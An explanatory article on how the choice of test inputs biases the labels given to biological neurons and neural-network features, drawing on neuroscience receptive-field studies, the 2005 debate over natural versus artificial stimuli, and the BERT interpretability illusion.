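# How the choice of test inputs biases the labels given to neurons and network features

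## What a unit's label is and how the test inputs enter it

Brains and artificial neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections) both consist of many small parts, and nobody can tell what a part does just by looking at it. Researchers usually test a part with inputs such as pictures or passages of text, note which ones produce a strong response, and write a short description, such as "vertical edges", "faces" or "words about mathematics". That description is the part's label. It depends on the inputs tried as well as on the part, so the same part can get a different label if researchers try different inputs.

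Neuroscientists met this problem first. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount how neuroscientists began with single cells that respond to an oriented bar or a face and treated them as an answer to how the brain represents objects. They later turned to the information that large groups of cells carry jointly. Research on vision networks then followed much the same path. Hu and colleagues' first principle is a warning that what a researcher observes depends partly on the operations used to observe it. The choice of inputs is one of those operations, and it is easy to forget because the finished label doesn't record it.

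Forgetting that a label depends on the test inputs can cause practical problems. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for researchers who check the labels inside language models before relying on them for work such as safety auditing. An auditor who searches for units labelled "deception" will miss one that responds to deception if somebody labelled it "theatre" because the test text was full of plays.

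### Units, activations and features

A unit is anything that receives a label: a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a feature, which needs a longer explanation.

A biological neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, and experimenters measure its response as its firing rate over a period of time. For example, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) showed monkeys each image for 100 milliseconds and averaged the firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds. An artificial neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token each layer of the model produces a list of activations, often thousands long. One can picture this list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

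Single artificial neurons often make poor units, because many of them are active on several unrelated things. One explanation, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, examine at length, is that a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions and stores them along overlapping directions. In their notation the list of activations $h$ is a weighted sum,

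$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that belongs to a property (say, "is written in French") and $f_i$ is how strongly the property is present. A feature is such a direction treated as one variable.

The directions in a trained network are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate model that learns to rewrite $h$ as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

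$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c .$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction, and each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The function $\sigma$ can be as simple as setting negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ so that $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$ while nearly all entries of $z$ are zero. According to Kim and colleagues, a typical dictionary holds between 16,384 and 262,144 features, of which fewer than 1% are usually active on any one input. Shi and colleagues prefer to call the entries of $z$ "latents", because no one has yet shown that they match the features the network itself uses. Most papers blur this distinction by using "feature" for both.

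Tuning is how a unit's response varies with properties of the input. A neuron in V1, the primary visual cortex, may respond most to a vertical edge and less and less as the edge turns away from vertical. Its tuning is the whole curve of responses across angles, of which the label "vertical edges" gives only the peak. Every label leaves out most of the tuning, which keeps the label short enough to be useful.

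### The labelling procedure

The procedure is nearly the same in both fields. An experimenter picks a set of inputs, records the unit's response to each, ranks the inputs by response and names what the top few have in common. The set of inputs is called the probe set here, after the "probe dataset" of Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Neuroscientists call it the stimulus set. The top few inputs are the unit's top-activating examples. In two easy cases from Kim and colleagues, a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label "mathematics", and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets the label "typos".

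Nobody can label 262,144 features by hand, so a language model now usually writes the labels. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes the common method: collect the samples from a large dataset that activate the feature most strongly, then give them to the labelling model with the activation at each token. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the corresponding method for vision models. A feature has a separate activation at each position in an image, so researchers typically average over positions to get one score per image. They then take the top-scoring images from a chosen evaluation set and ask a model what those images share. Some versions black out the patches where the feature is inactive, or overlay a heat map, to show the labelling model which parts of the image activate the feature.

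In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) brought the method back to biological neurons, studying 438 in V1 of macaque monkeys and 205 in V4, a mid-level visual area. They ran 1.2 million photographs through a digital twin, a network trained to predict each neuron's firing using recordings made while monkeys looked at natural images. For each neuron they kept the 15 photographs with the highest predicted response, and for neurons active enough at rest to show suppression they also kept the 15 with the lowest. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the photographs and condensed each set of captions into a description. Gemini described one V4 neuron as selective for a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like shape.

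A label produced this way is a conjecture. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats such descriptions as hypotheses that still need validation, and criticizes the field for regularly mistaking them for conclusions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which labels a handful of features from their top-activating examples, calls the results "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. Kim and colleagues point out that features come out of training without a true description to check a label against.

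### One unit, two labels

The procedure can go wrong even when every step is done properly. Suppose a unit responds to round, warm-coloured things, and its activation is ten times the product of an image's roundness and warmth, each scored from 0 to 1. One experimenter tests the unit on five street photographs, and another tests it on five photographs taken in a kitchen.

| Probe set | Image | Roundness | Warmth | Activation |
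|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Face in sunlight | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Street | Face in shade | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Street | Red car | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Street | White clock | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Street | Brick wall | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | Orange | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Kitchen | Peach | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Kitchen | Banana | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Kitchen | Wooden spoon | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
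| Kitchen | White plate | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The first experimenter looks at the two strongest images, sees two faces and writes "face". The second sees an orange and a peach and writes "fruit". Both describe their images accurately. The first experimenter's label also fits all of that experimenter's data perfectly, because any cut-off between 2.7 and 4.8 separates the two faces from everything else. The second experimenter's data included a clue that the label was wrong, a banana that barely activates the unit, but the experimenter looked only at the top two images.

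### Coverage, composition and selection

The example contains more than one kind of mistake, and it helps to keep them apart because they need different repairs.

**Coverage bias** arises when the probe set lacks an input that would drive the unit. The street set has no fruit in it, and adding ten thousand more street portraits would not change that. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, note that the diversity of the examples limits every labelling method that relies on a dataset. Wang and Ponce observe that most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no relation in meaning, such as one neuron driven by a centipede, a truck and a bridge. If the probe set had contained only vehicles, that neuron would have been labelled a truck cell. A probe set can also lack a whole dimension of the input. The V1 images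 in the study by Lad and colleagues were all greyscale, so the labels could not include how those neurons respond to colour.

A coverage gap can also leave a unit with no label. If the set contains nothing close to what the unit responds to most strongly, its top-ranked inputs will be unrelated to each other and activate it only weakly, so the experimenter judges it uninterpretable. Lad and colleagues suspect that small stimulus sets have made single neurons look less interpretable than they are.

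**Composition bias** arises when the effective inputs are all present but in unrepresentative proportions. Suppose that one portrait in a hundred shows a round, flushed face by lamplight, with roundness and warmth both 0.9, which gives an activation of 8.1. A set with 10,000 portraits and 3 oranges has 100 such faces. Its ten strongest images are 3 oranges and 7 faces, so the label will be "face", with the oranges as puzzling exceptions. For the same unit, a set with 300 portraits and 100 oranges has only 3 such faces, and its ten strongest images are all oranges. The proportions affect the label because a category with more images tends to have more extreme activations, and the procedure uses only the strongest images.

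To measure how much labels depend on the test images, Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons in a scene-classification model twice, once using an image collection called ADE20k and once using another called Pascal. Their method matches each neuron's activity against concepts already marked in the images. For 60 of the 123 neurons, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. When they tested the concept from one collection on the other, it usually scored below the method's own threshold, which is evidence against the idea that these neurons respond to both concepts. They suspect that the make-up of the collections causes the differences. Dogs, for instance, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. The comparison does not separate the effect of different proportions from that of concepts missing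 from a collection, so some of the 60 may be cases of coverage bias. Other neurons kept similar labels, with "autobus" becoming "bus" and "plant" becoming "potted-plant". *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports the same problem in a language model, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed with each collection of text.

**Selection bias** arises after recording, when whoever writes the label sees only some of the responses. For example, if a unit is tested on 100 oranges, 100 peaches and 100 sunlit faces, and the ten strongest responses are all to oranges, the label is "orange", even though the faces reached 62% of the oranges' activation in the same recording. Actual procedures are far more selective. Lad and colleagues used 15 photographs to represent what excites each neuron, one in 80,000 of those they screened. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026),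 the labelling model receives at most ten excerpts of at most 71 tokens each, so each feature's label is based on at most 710 tokens of text.

Top-activating examples are especially bad at showing where a unit fails to respond. Shi and colleagues discuss a feature, found by a sparse autoencoder in the language model Gemma 2 2B, that is active on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a more specific feature is active instead. A labeller who sees only the strongest examples will see only S-words and cannot discover the exception.

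Selection bias is the easiest of these to fix, because the responses already exist and the experimenter only has to look at more of them. Rebalancing the recordings often fixes composition bias, if the experimenter knows which kinds of input the set contains. Fixing a coverage gap requires new inputs, which the experimenter first has to think of.

### Recording from a brain and running a network

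How much each bias matters depends on what an experimenter can do with the unit, and here the two fields differ a good deal.

A frozen network, one whose training has stopped, gives the same activation whenever it gets the same full input. The whole passage must be the same because a feature's activation at the word "bank" also depends on the text before it. Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists this repeatability among the reasons networks are easier to study than brains. There is no recording noise or fatigue, and a researcher who forgot to test something can go back to exactly the same neuron, as can a colleague at another institution. Neuroscientists soon lose access to the cell they are studying because probes cannot stay in forever, and the cell's tuning may change even while they are recording it.

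A neuron's response can shift within a fraction of a second. Wang and Ponce found that neurons in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area, responded more to textures at first and then more to the features of objects. The label of such a neuron therefore depends on when the experimenter counts the pulses as well as on the pictures. Because a weak response may be noise, a careful experimenter also repeats the stimuli, which leaves less time for new ones.

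Recording time limits how many images a neuron can be tested on. Lad and colleagues put the traditional range at hundreds to thousands of stimuli per neuron. At the pace Wang and Ponce used, 100 milliseconds of image followed by 150 of blank screen, a monkey would need more than 83 hours of unbroken viewing to see 1.2 million photographs once. Lad and colleagues used a digital twin, a model that predicts neural responses, to get around this limit. The twin can be tested on far more images, but its responses are still predictions, learned from the images the monkeys actually saw. Coverage is therefore a constant concern for anyone recording from a brain. Neuroscientists have often handled it by building a small stimulus set around a hypothesis about the cell, which uses the recording time well if the hypothesis is roughly right.

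Networks impose no comparable limit. Google's Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, used 4 billion tokens of text to train its dictionaries of about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those of about a million, according to the settings listed in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). But researchers still have to choose which inputs to use, and convenience weighs heavily in that choice. In the image work that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined, researchers chose probe sets almost entirely by which collections already had concepts marked in them. The labeller's attention is also limited. Kim and colleagues note that researchers who inspect features by hand typically manage around a hundred, out of dictionaries that start at 16,384.

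## Choosing simple patterns or natural scenes as stimuli

Vision researchers had perhaps an hour or two with each cell and spent most of it showing simple patterns. Small spots of light show where in the visual field a cell responds, and bars show which angle it prefers. Gratings (stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly) also show which stripe width it prefers. In visual noise, every patch of the screen flickers at random, so an experimenter can try thousands of patterns without deciding beforehand which ones matter. According to *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch, 2022), much of vision research took this reductionist approach because natural scenes are so complex that studying responses to them seems daunting even in the retina, one of the best-studied parts of the nervous system.

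A grating has only a few properties, such as angle, stripe width and contrast. An experimenter can change one and hold the rest constant, so a change in firing must come from that property. Two photographs of a street, by contrast, differ in thousands of ways.

However, simple patterns can only reveal responses to features the experimenter thinks to include. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were projecting spots from glass slides onto a screen in front of a cat, with little success, when a cell fired vigorously as they inserted a slide. The edge of the glass had cast a faint moving line on the screen. This accidental stimulus helped them discover that V1 cells are tuned to orientation.

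Researchers hoped that tuning measured with simple patterns would carry over to natural scenes. Wang and Ponce point out that it often doesn't, even in V1, where neurons with textbook tuning to contours often fire more to particular photographs.

### Estimating a receptive field

A cell's receptive field is, loosely, the part of the visual field where light affects its firing, but modellers use the term more precisely. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, describe it as a set of weights, one for each point in the image. The predicted response is the sum of the brightness at each point multiplied by that point's weight, so an image that resembles the pattern of weights gives a large predicted response. For many cells in the retina, the weights form a small central disc with a ring of opposite sign around it, and for many in V1 they form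 elongated stripes.

A cell also responds to what was on the screen a moment ago, so the full version has a weight for each point at each recent moment. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, write the predicted firing rate, leaving out noise, as

$$r(t) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i \sum_u h(x_i,u)\, s(x_i,t-u) - \theta\Big).$$

Here $s(x_i,t-u)$ is the brightness at point $x_i$ at time $u$ before $t$, $h$ is the weight, and $\theta$ is a threshold below which the cell does not fire.

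When the stimulus is noise, the experimenter can easily estimate the weights by averaging all the images that came just before a pulse. This is called the spike-triggered average. Each patch flickers independently of the others, so a patch that is reliably bright in the average must have helped to cause the pulses.

In natural images neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, and the simple average goes wrong. Suppose a cell responds only to the left of two points whose brightnesses have a correlation of 0.9. The average will give the left point a weight of 1 and the right point a weight of 0.9, although the cell receives nothing from the right point. Regression corrects for this by dividing out the correlations among the stimuli:

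$$\hat h = C_{ss}^{-1}\, \frac{S^{T} r}{T}.$$

Each row of $S$ holds the recent stimulus at one of $T$ moments, $r$ lists the responses, and $C_{ss}$ records how each pair of stimulus values varies together. For the cell with two points, the formula gives the correct weights of 1 and 0.

The correction requires about five times as much data at a correlation of 0.9, and about fifty times as much at 0.99, to reach the same precision as with independent points. David and Gallant found that inverting $C_{ss}$ directly for their natural movies would mostly have amplified noise, because it was nearly singular. They therefore set the weights to zero wherever the movies carried too little signal to estimate them. A zero in such a map can mean either that the cell is insensitive to that feature or that the stimuli could not test whether it is.

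A fitted receptive field can work very well under the conditions used to fit it. Carandini and colleagues show a model of one guinea-pig retinal cell that was fitted to 100 seconds of flickering noise and captured 81% of the variance in the cell's response to new noise. But they warn that the model's performance would fall quickly if almost anything about the test stimulus changed. Higher contrast, for instance, makes the cell less sensitive and shortens the time over which it sums light.

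### How the best linear fit changes with the inputs

These fits assume the response is a weighted sum, apart from a threshold. If it is not, the best-fitting weights depend on which inputs the experimenter used, even if the cell never changes and the recording has no noise.

Take a unit whose response to a single property $x$ is $r = x^2$. The slope of the best straight line through the data is the covariance of $x$ and $r$ divided by the variance of $x$:

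$$\text{slope} = \frac{E[x^3] - E[x]\,E[x^2]}{E[x^2] - E[x]^2},$$

where $E$ means the average over the inputs tested. If $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The numerator and the denominator both come to 1/12, so the slope is +1. On the range from −1 to 0 the numerator changes sign and the slope is −1. On the full range from −1 to 1 the positive and negative halves cancel.

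| Inputs tested | Best-fitting line | Slope | Correlation of $x$ with $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $x - 1/6$ | +1 | 0.97 |
| −1 to 0 | $-x - 1/6$ | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 to 1 | $1/3$ | 0 | 0 |

The first experimenter would report that the unit prefers high values of $x$, the second that it prefers low values, and the third that $x$ has no effect on it. The first two would be quite confident, because each of their fitted lines explains 94% of the variance and would do as well on fresh inputs from the same range. Testing on held-out data, the usual protection against a bad fit, would reveal the problem only if those data came from outside that range. This unit is hypothetical, but researchers have since found single cells with opposite tuning for faces and for other objects.

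The bottom row has a close counterpart in V1. Many cells there, called complex cells, respond to an edge at the right angle whichever side is bright. Light at any given point sometimes raises the firing and sometimes lowers it, and the two effects cancel. David and Gallant fitted the weighted-sum model to one such neuron using natural movies. The resulting map had no visible orientation tuning and explained 3% of the variance in responses to a held-out movie. They then refitted the weights to the same recordings, describing each frame by how much contrast it contained at each orientation and stripe width and ignoring where the light and dark parts fell. The new map showed clear tuning to vertical patterns and explained 37% of the variance.

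The second model predicted responses significantly better than the plain weighted sum for 31 of 72 V1 neurons in two monkeys, and significantly worse for 11. David and Gallant could correct for noise and limited data in 49 of the neurons. For these, they estimated that the plain weighted sum could explain 21% of the response variance and the second model 40%. The remaining 60% comes from nonlinear behaviour that neither model contains, which is enough that changing the stimuli could change the fit.

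Christianson, Sahani and Linden (2008) showed in *The Consequences of Response Nonlinearities for Interpretation of Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* that a model fitted to an auditory cell's responses can give weight to parts of a sound that have no effect on the cell, even when the stimuli are uncorrelated. For example, let $x$ be −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and let a second property $y$ be 1 whenever $x$ is −1 or 1, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ is zero. If a unit computes $x^2$ and receives nothing from $y$, its response still equals $y$ on every trial. Regression therefore gives $y$ a weight of 1 and $x$ a weight of 0, even though the unit responds only to $x$. Stimuli avoid this error only if their properties are fully independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated and one that natural sounds and scenes don't meet.

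A cell with one fixed, nonlinear rule can have a receptive field that changes with the stimuli. Christianson and colleagues therefore argue that such a change is not enough to show that the cell has adapted to the stimuli.

### The same cells under two kinds of stimulus

David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques while showing them a movie that imitated what a neuron receives as the eyes move around a natural scene, and also a rapid sequence of gratings. They fitted the same type of model to each recording and used both to predict responses to a new natural movie. The model fitted to natural stimuli predicted responses more than twice as accurately on average as the model fitted to gratings, and it did better for over three-quarters of the neurons.

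The detailed results count less against gratings than the main result suggests. The two receptive fields differed mainly in their inhibitory parts, the patterns and delays at which a stimulus lowers the firing rate. The excitatory parts, from which an experimenter would take a label such as "vertical edges", differed less. The test also favored the natural-movie model, because both models had to predict responses to a natural movie.

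The blog post *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields* (2012) describes a fairer comparison by Vargha Talebi and Curtis Baker. They mapped simple cells in area 18, another early visual area, with natural images, white noise and flashed bars, then used the map from each kind of stimulus to predict responses to the others. Maps from natural images generalized best.

In hearing, the change can be much larger. For *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2012), Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz recorded from the auditory cortex of ten anaesthetized guinea pigs. They played nine recordings of guinea-pig calls (purrs, whistles and chutters) and nine synthetic sounds called ripples, whose energy drifts smoothly across pitch and time. Each sound lasted about two seconds, and the animals heard each one 20 times. The researchers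 matched the two sets for average loudness, range of pitches and rate of change, which removes the most obvious reasons for a difference. A receptive field here has a weight for each pitch at each recent moment.

Of 92 cells that responded reliably to pure tones, 42 gave a usable receptive field with both calls and ripples. The similarity between a cell's two fields averaged 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical shapes and 0 means unrelated ones. The preferred pitch under calls did not correlate significantly with the preferred pitch under ripples. Only half of the cells had a significant excitatory response in the call field at the pitch and delay where the ripple field peaked.

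Some of that disagreement must come from estimating many weights from so little sound. To find out how much, Laudanski and colleagues simulated 42 cells that computed weighted sums, with firing rates and reliability like those of the recorded cells, and analyzed them the same way. The similarity between the two maps averaged 0.62 for the simulated cells. Limited data and the differences between the sounds can therefore lower the similarity well below 1, but not close to 0.15. Laudanski and colleagues attribute the rest to nonlinear responses. They tested whether rapid bursts of pulses were responsible by deleting the bursts and fitting again. The similarity fell to 0.10, so bursts were not the cause.

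Predictions across the two sets were poor as well. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

| Receptive field fitted to | Predicting calls | Predicting ripples |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Ripples | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The real cells' advantage for natural sounds (0.30 against 0.17) also appeared in the simulated cells (0.37 against 0.26), which had no built-in preference for guinea-pig calls. Something about the structure of calls makes responses to them easier to predict, so the advantage alone doesn't show that natural sounds are better stimuli. The 0.30 is also low, since two halves of the repeated trials for the same call correlated at 0.55, so for these cells a receptive field was a weak summary of responses even to the sounds used to fit it.

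Not every comparison finds a large change between stimulus types. *Probing feature selectivity of neurons in primary visual cortex with natural stimuli* (2004) reports that the main properties of V1 receptive fields were consistent across noise, natural stimuli and moving gratings. It also found that spike-triggered methods, applied to natural stimuli, seriously distorted the receptive fields of most cells for which they gave a result. Some published differences between stimulus types may therefore come from the estimation method.

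Noise has a different weakness because it rarely contains a strong example of any pattern. A long, sharp edge would appear only if many random patches lined up by chance. Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020), in *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells*, compared the responses of cells in cat V1 to noise and to natural scenes of the same overall contrast, using a model that allows each cell several sets of weights. Natural scenes revealed about twice as many sets. The cells also fired more to natural scenes, but this did not explain the difference. The more likely reason is that particular patterns reach much higher contrast in natural scenes than in noise.

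### The dispute over natural stimuli

By 2005, enough researchers had switched to photographs and films that the change provoked an argument, and that December *Nature Neuroscience* published an essay from each side.

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argued that natural images are too difficult to work with to be useful for exploring visual computations. They based their case partly on the history of models of V1 cells. The early model, one or two sets of weights followed by a threshold, had proved incomplete, so researchers had added several mechanisms, including adjustments for brightness and contrast, adaptation to recent stimulation, and suppression by patterns outside the receptive field. Researchers found all of these mechanisms using synthetic stimuli such as bars and gratings.

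Rust and Movshon also objected to the correlations in natural images. When a neuron fires at a picture, the cause may be the feature the experimenter has in mind or something that usually accompanies it. Separating the two requires assumptions about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out. They thought models predicted responses to natural scenes poorly because experimenters were fitting versions of the early model without the known additions. Experimenters then treated the model's failure as a sign that natural scenes had exposed something new.

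This last argument is a good one, and it is compatible with the 60% that David and Gallant could not explain. Rust and Movshon wrote that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the extended model failed to capture. But they granted that nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell, so it had not been tested much.

Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, accepted that most current ideas about sensory processing came from simple stimuli. But they doubted that such stimuli alone could explain the tasks an animal faces in life, and they considered natural stimuli vital. Some of the evidence for this view came from experiments with hybrid images. Felsen and colleagues (2005) compared how sensitive cortical cells were to visual features in natural images, random patterns, and synthetic images that shared only some of the statistics of natural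 ones. They concluded that the surrounding context changes a cell's response to a feature, an effect that experimenters will miss if they show features in isolation.

Some of the retina's output cells respond when a patch of the image moves differently from its background, as when an animal moves through grass. NeuWrite West's *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed* quotes a passage explaining that under flickering noise these cells have "perfectly bland-looking center-surround receptive fields". Flickering noise never contains a patch moving against its background, so this is a case of coverage bias.

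Rust and Movshon could fairly reply that an experimenter can build that stimulus from plain stripes, but the experimenter would have to think of it first. They conceded most of this point. They allowed that natural stimuli "may be the best or even the only way to begin" studying neurons in higher visual areas, whose circuitry is unknown. They also accepted natural scenes as the standard test for any finished model, and thought it foolish to design artificial stimuli without considering the structure of natural ones.

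The two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Yang Dan and Nicole Rust were both co-authors of the review by Carandini and colleagues, published a month earlier. It opens with the statement that the ultimate test of knowledge about the visual system is predicting its response to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. The two sides still disagreed about whether research on early vision was at the exploring stage. Rust and Movshon thought that research on V1 had moved past it. Bruno Olshausen, another co-author of the review, argued there that V1 was far from completely understood.

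For labelling, the concession about higher areas matters more than the disagreement over V1. The units people want to label nearly always work in unknown ways, and for such units both essays recommend starting with a broad set of natural inputs. The essays disagree about what to do next, and there Rust and Movshon have the better argument. A photograph that drives a cell could do so for hundreds of reasons, and finding the right one requires controlled stimuli.

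Some stimuli combine the two approaches. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* describes synthetic textures that reproduce many statistics of natural ones, each paired with a noise image that has the same mix of orientations and stripe widths but lacks the higher-order structure. On average, V1 neurons fire equally to both, while neurons in V2, the next visual area, fire more to the naturalistic version. An experimenter who used only the noise images would miss V2's sensitivity to higher-order structure, and one who used only photographs would struggle to tell which image property caused the response. Experimenters can also use a neuron's own responses to steer an image generator, as Wang and Ponce did.

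### Testing a model on another kind of stimulus

With larger recordings and deep networks, researchers can now fit far more flexible models than they could in 2005. If the problem came only from fitting weighted sums to nonlinear cells, a flexible model trained on one kind of stimulus might be expected to predict responses to another.

So far that has not happened reliably. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation* compares traditional models with convolutional networks on recordings made during white noise and naturalistic movies. No model of either type trained on one stimulus could accurately predict responses to the other. The receptive fields also differed, with a stronger surround under natural stimulation. The paper interprets this as retinal processing that depends on the statistics of the stimulus. That may be right, but the warning from Christianson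 and colleagues still applies, because a flexible model can also go wrong wherever its training stimuli gave it no evidence. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning models reveal diverse computations in the retina under natural scenes*, had more encouraging results going from natural to artificial stimuli. Their networks accurately described retinal responses to natural scenes and generalized to a range of other phenomena.

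Researchers have recently begun using artificial stimuli to test models fitted to natural scenes. The Natural Scenes Dataset, used in hundreds of projects, holds brain scans of eight people who together viewed more than 70,000 photographs. The scans measure small volumes of brain tissue rather than single neurons, but the problem of coverage is the same. Gifford (2025) notes that even large datasets like this one typically draw their images from a single visual distribution. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* adds the same eight people's responses to 284 controlled synthetic images. These images revealed differences between models of the brain that the photographs had not. Models performed worse the further the responses lay from the data used to fit them.

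*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* makes a similar point about a model of human vision. Large collections of natural images can misrepresent basic phenomena such as masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Artificial patterns showed how the model had to change to reproduce masking. The corrected version remained competitive on the natural images, so it would have been hard to distinguish the two versions using natural images alone.

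This is the same problem as with the $x^2$ unit, where the fit explained 94% of the variance but gave the wrong rule. Rust and Movshon wanted researchers to build models from artificial stimuli and test them on natural ones. The later work suggests that the order matters less than they thought, provided that researchers test the model on a different kind of stimulus from the one they used to fit it.

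## Choosing the text or images a network is labelled from

Both of the 2005 essays recommended a broad set of natural inputs for exploring units whose workings are unknown. People who label artificial networks have nearly always used such inputs, usually taken from a large existing collection of images or text, called a corpus. Even when a corpus has hundreds of thousands of sentences, a pattern among the few that activate a unit most strongly may not come from the unit. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Tolga Bolukbasi and six colleagues at Google, was the first paper to show this clearly in a language model.

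### Three readings of one neuron

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the language model BERT 624,712 sentences from four corpora and recorded 768 neuron activations from its final layer, which programmers commonly use as a summary of the sentence. For a random selection of these neurons, they read the ten sentences in a corpus that activated each neuron most.

The same neuron can seem to represent different things depending on the corpus used to label it. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 of one network asked what a particular song means. Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering set based on Wikipedia, the ones that activated it most described historical events and opened with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the ones that activated it most described a character taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.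 Each corpus on its own would have supported a confident label.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating examples or chosen at random. Some sets came from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
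|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's activation | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The middle row is the most damaging because arbitrary mixtures of neurons, which nobody expects to stand for concepts, gave patterns as often as the neurons did. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper reports no confidence intervals, and with so few sets it could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions. Still, both rates are far above the 14% for chance. A clear pattern among the top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

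The patterns also changed with the corpus, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. That average comes from few neurons, since the published breakdown has only five to eight neuron sets per corpus, but nothing in it suggests that neuron 221 was unusual.

### Why each corpus gives its own pattern

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each corpus covers a narrow range of possible English sentences. When they plotted BERT's activations for all the sentences, the four corpora formed separate clusters, and a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. A neuron's strongest Quora sentences and its strongest novel sentences therefore come from different regions of the activation space, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble each other.

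That explains why the patterns differ. The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings. If one question about a song lies far out along some direction, other questions about songs lie close to that question and also rank near the top. An annotator then sees ten similar sentences even if the direction has nothing to do with songs.

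To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbour in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for directions without one (0.010), where the maximum is 1. The difference is statistically reliable, but both numbers are small, so they are better evidence that clustering contributes to the patterns than that it explains most of them.

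In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences that lay furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. The researchers removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and then the most distant 10%, but the illusion persisted both times.

The third cause is the annotators. One of the six found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

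The paper then distinguishes three ways a network can represent a concept. A **global concept** becomes steadily more common along a direction, from any starting point. A **dataset-level concept** does so only among sentences like those in one corpus. A **local concept** forms a cluster but does not become more common along any direction. A label can justifiably leave out the corpus only if the concept is global.

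To see how many directions carry global concepts, the researchers took 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences by activation, split the list into five equal groups, and checked whether a token's frequency rose steadily or fell steadily from group to group. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-token pairs. In any single corpus, between 23% and 30% of pairs showed one, but only 1.9% showed one in all four.

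Chance would almost never produce a trend in four corpora at once, so global directions exist in BERT. But they account for about one in fourteen of the trends that a researcher with a single corpus would find, and the tokens involved are mostly grammatical words such as "can", "is" and "that". This test used every sentence instead of the top ten. Looking at more of the responses would reduce selection bias, but it would not have corrected these labels, because the relationship between the neuron and the token differs between corpora, just as the slope of the $x^2$ unit differs between ranges of inputs.

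All of this comes from one fairly small model, mostly from its final layer. The researchers looked informally at two earlier layers and thought the same thing happened there.

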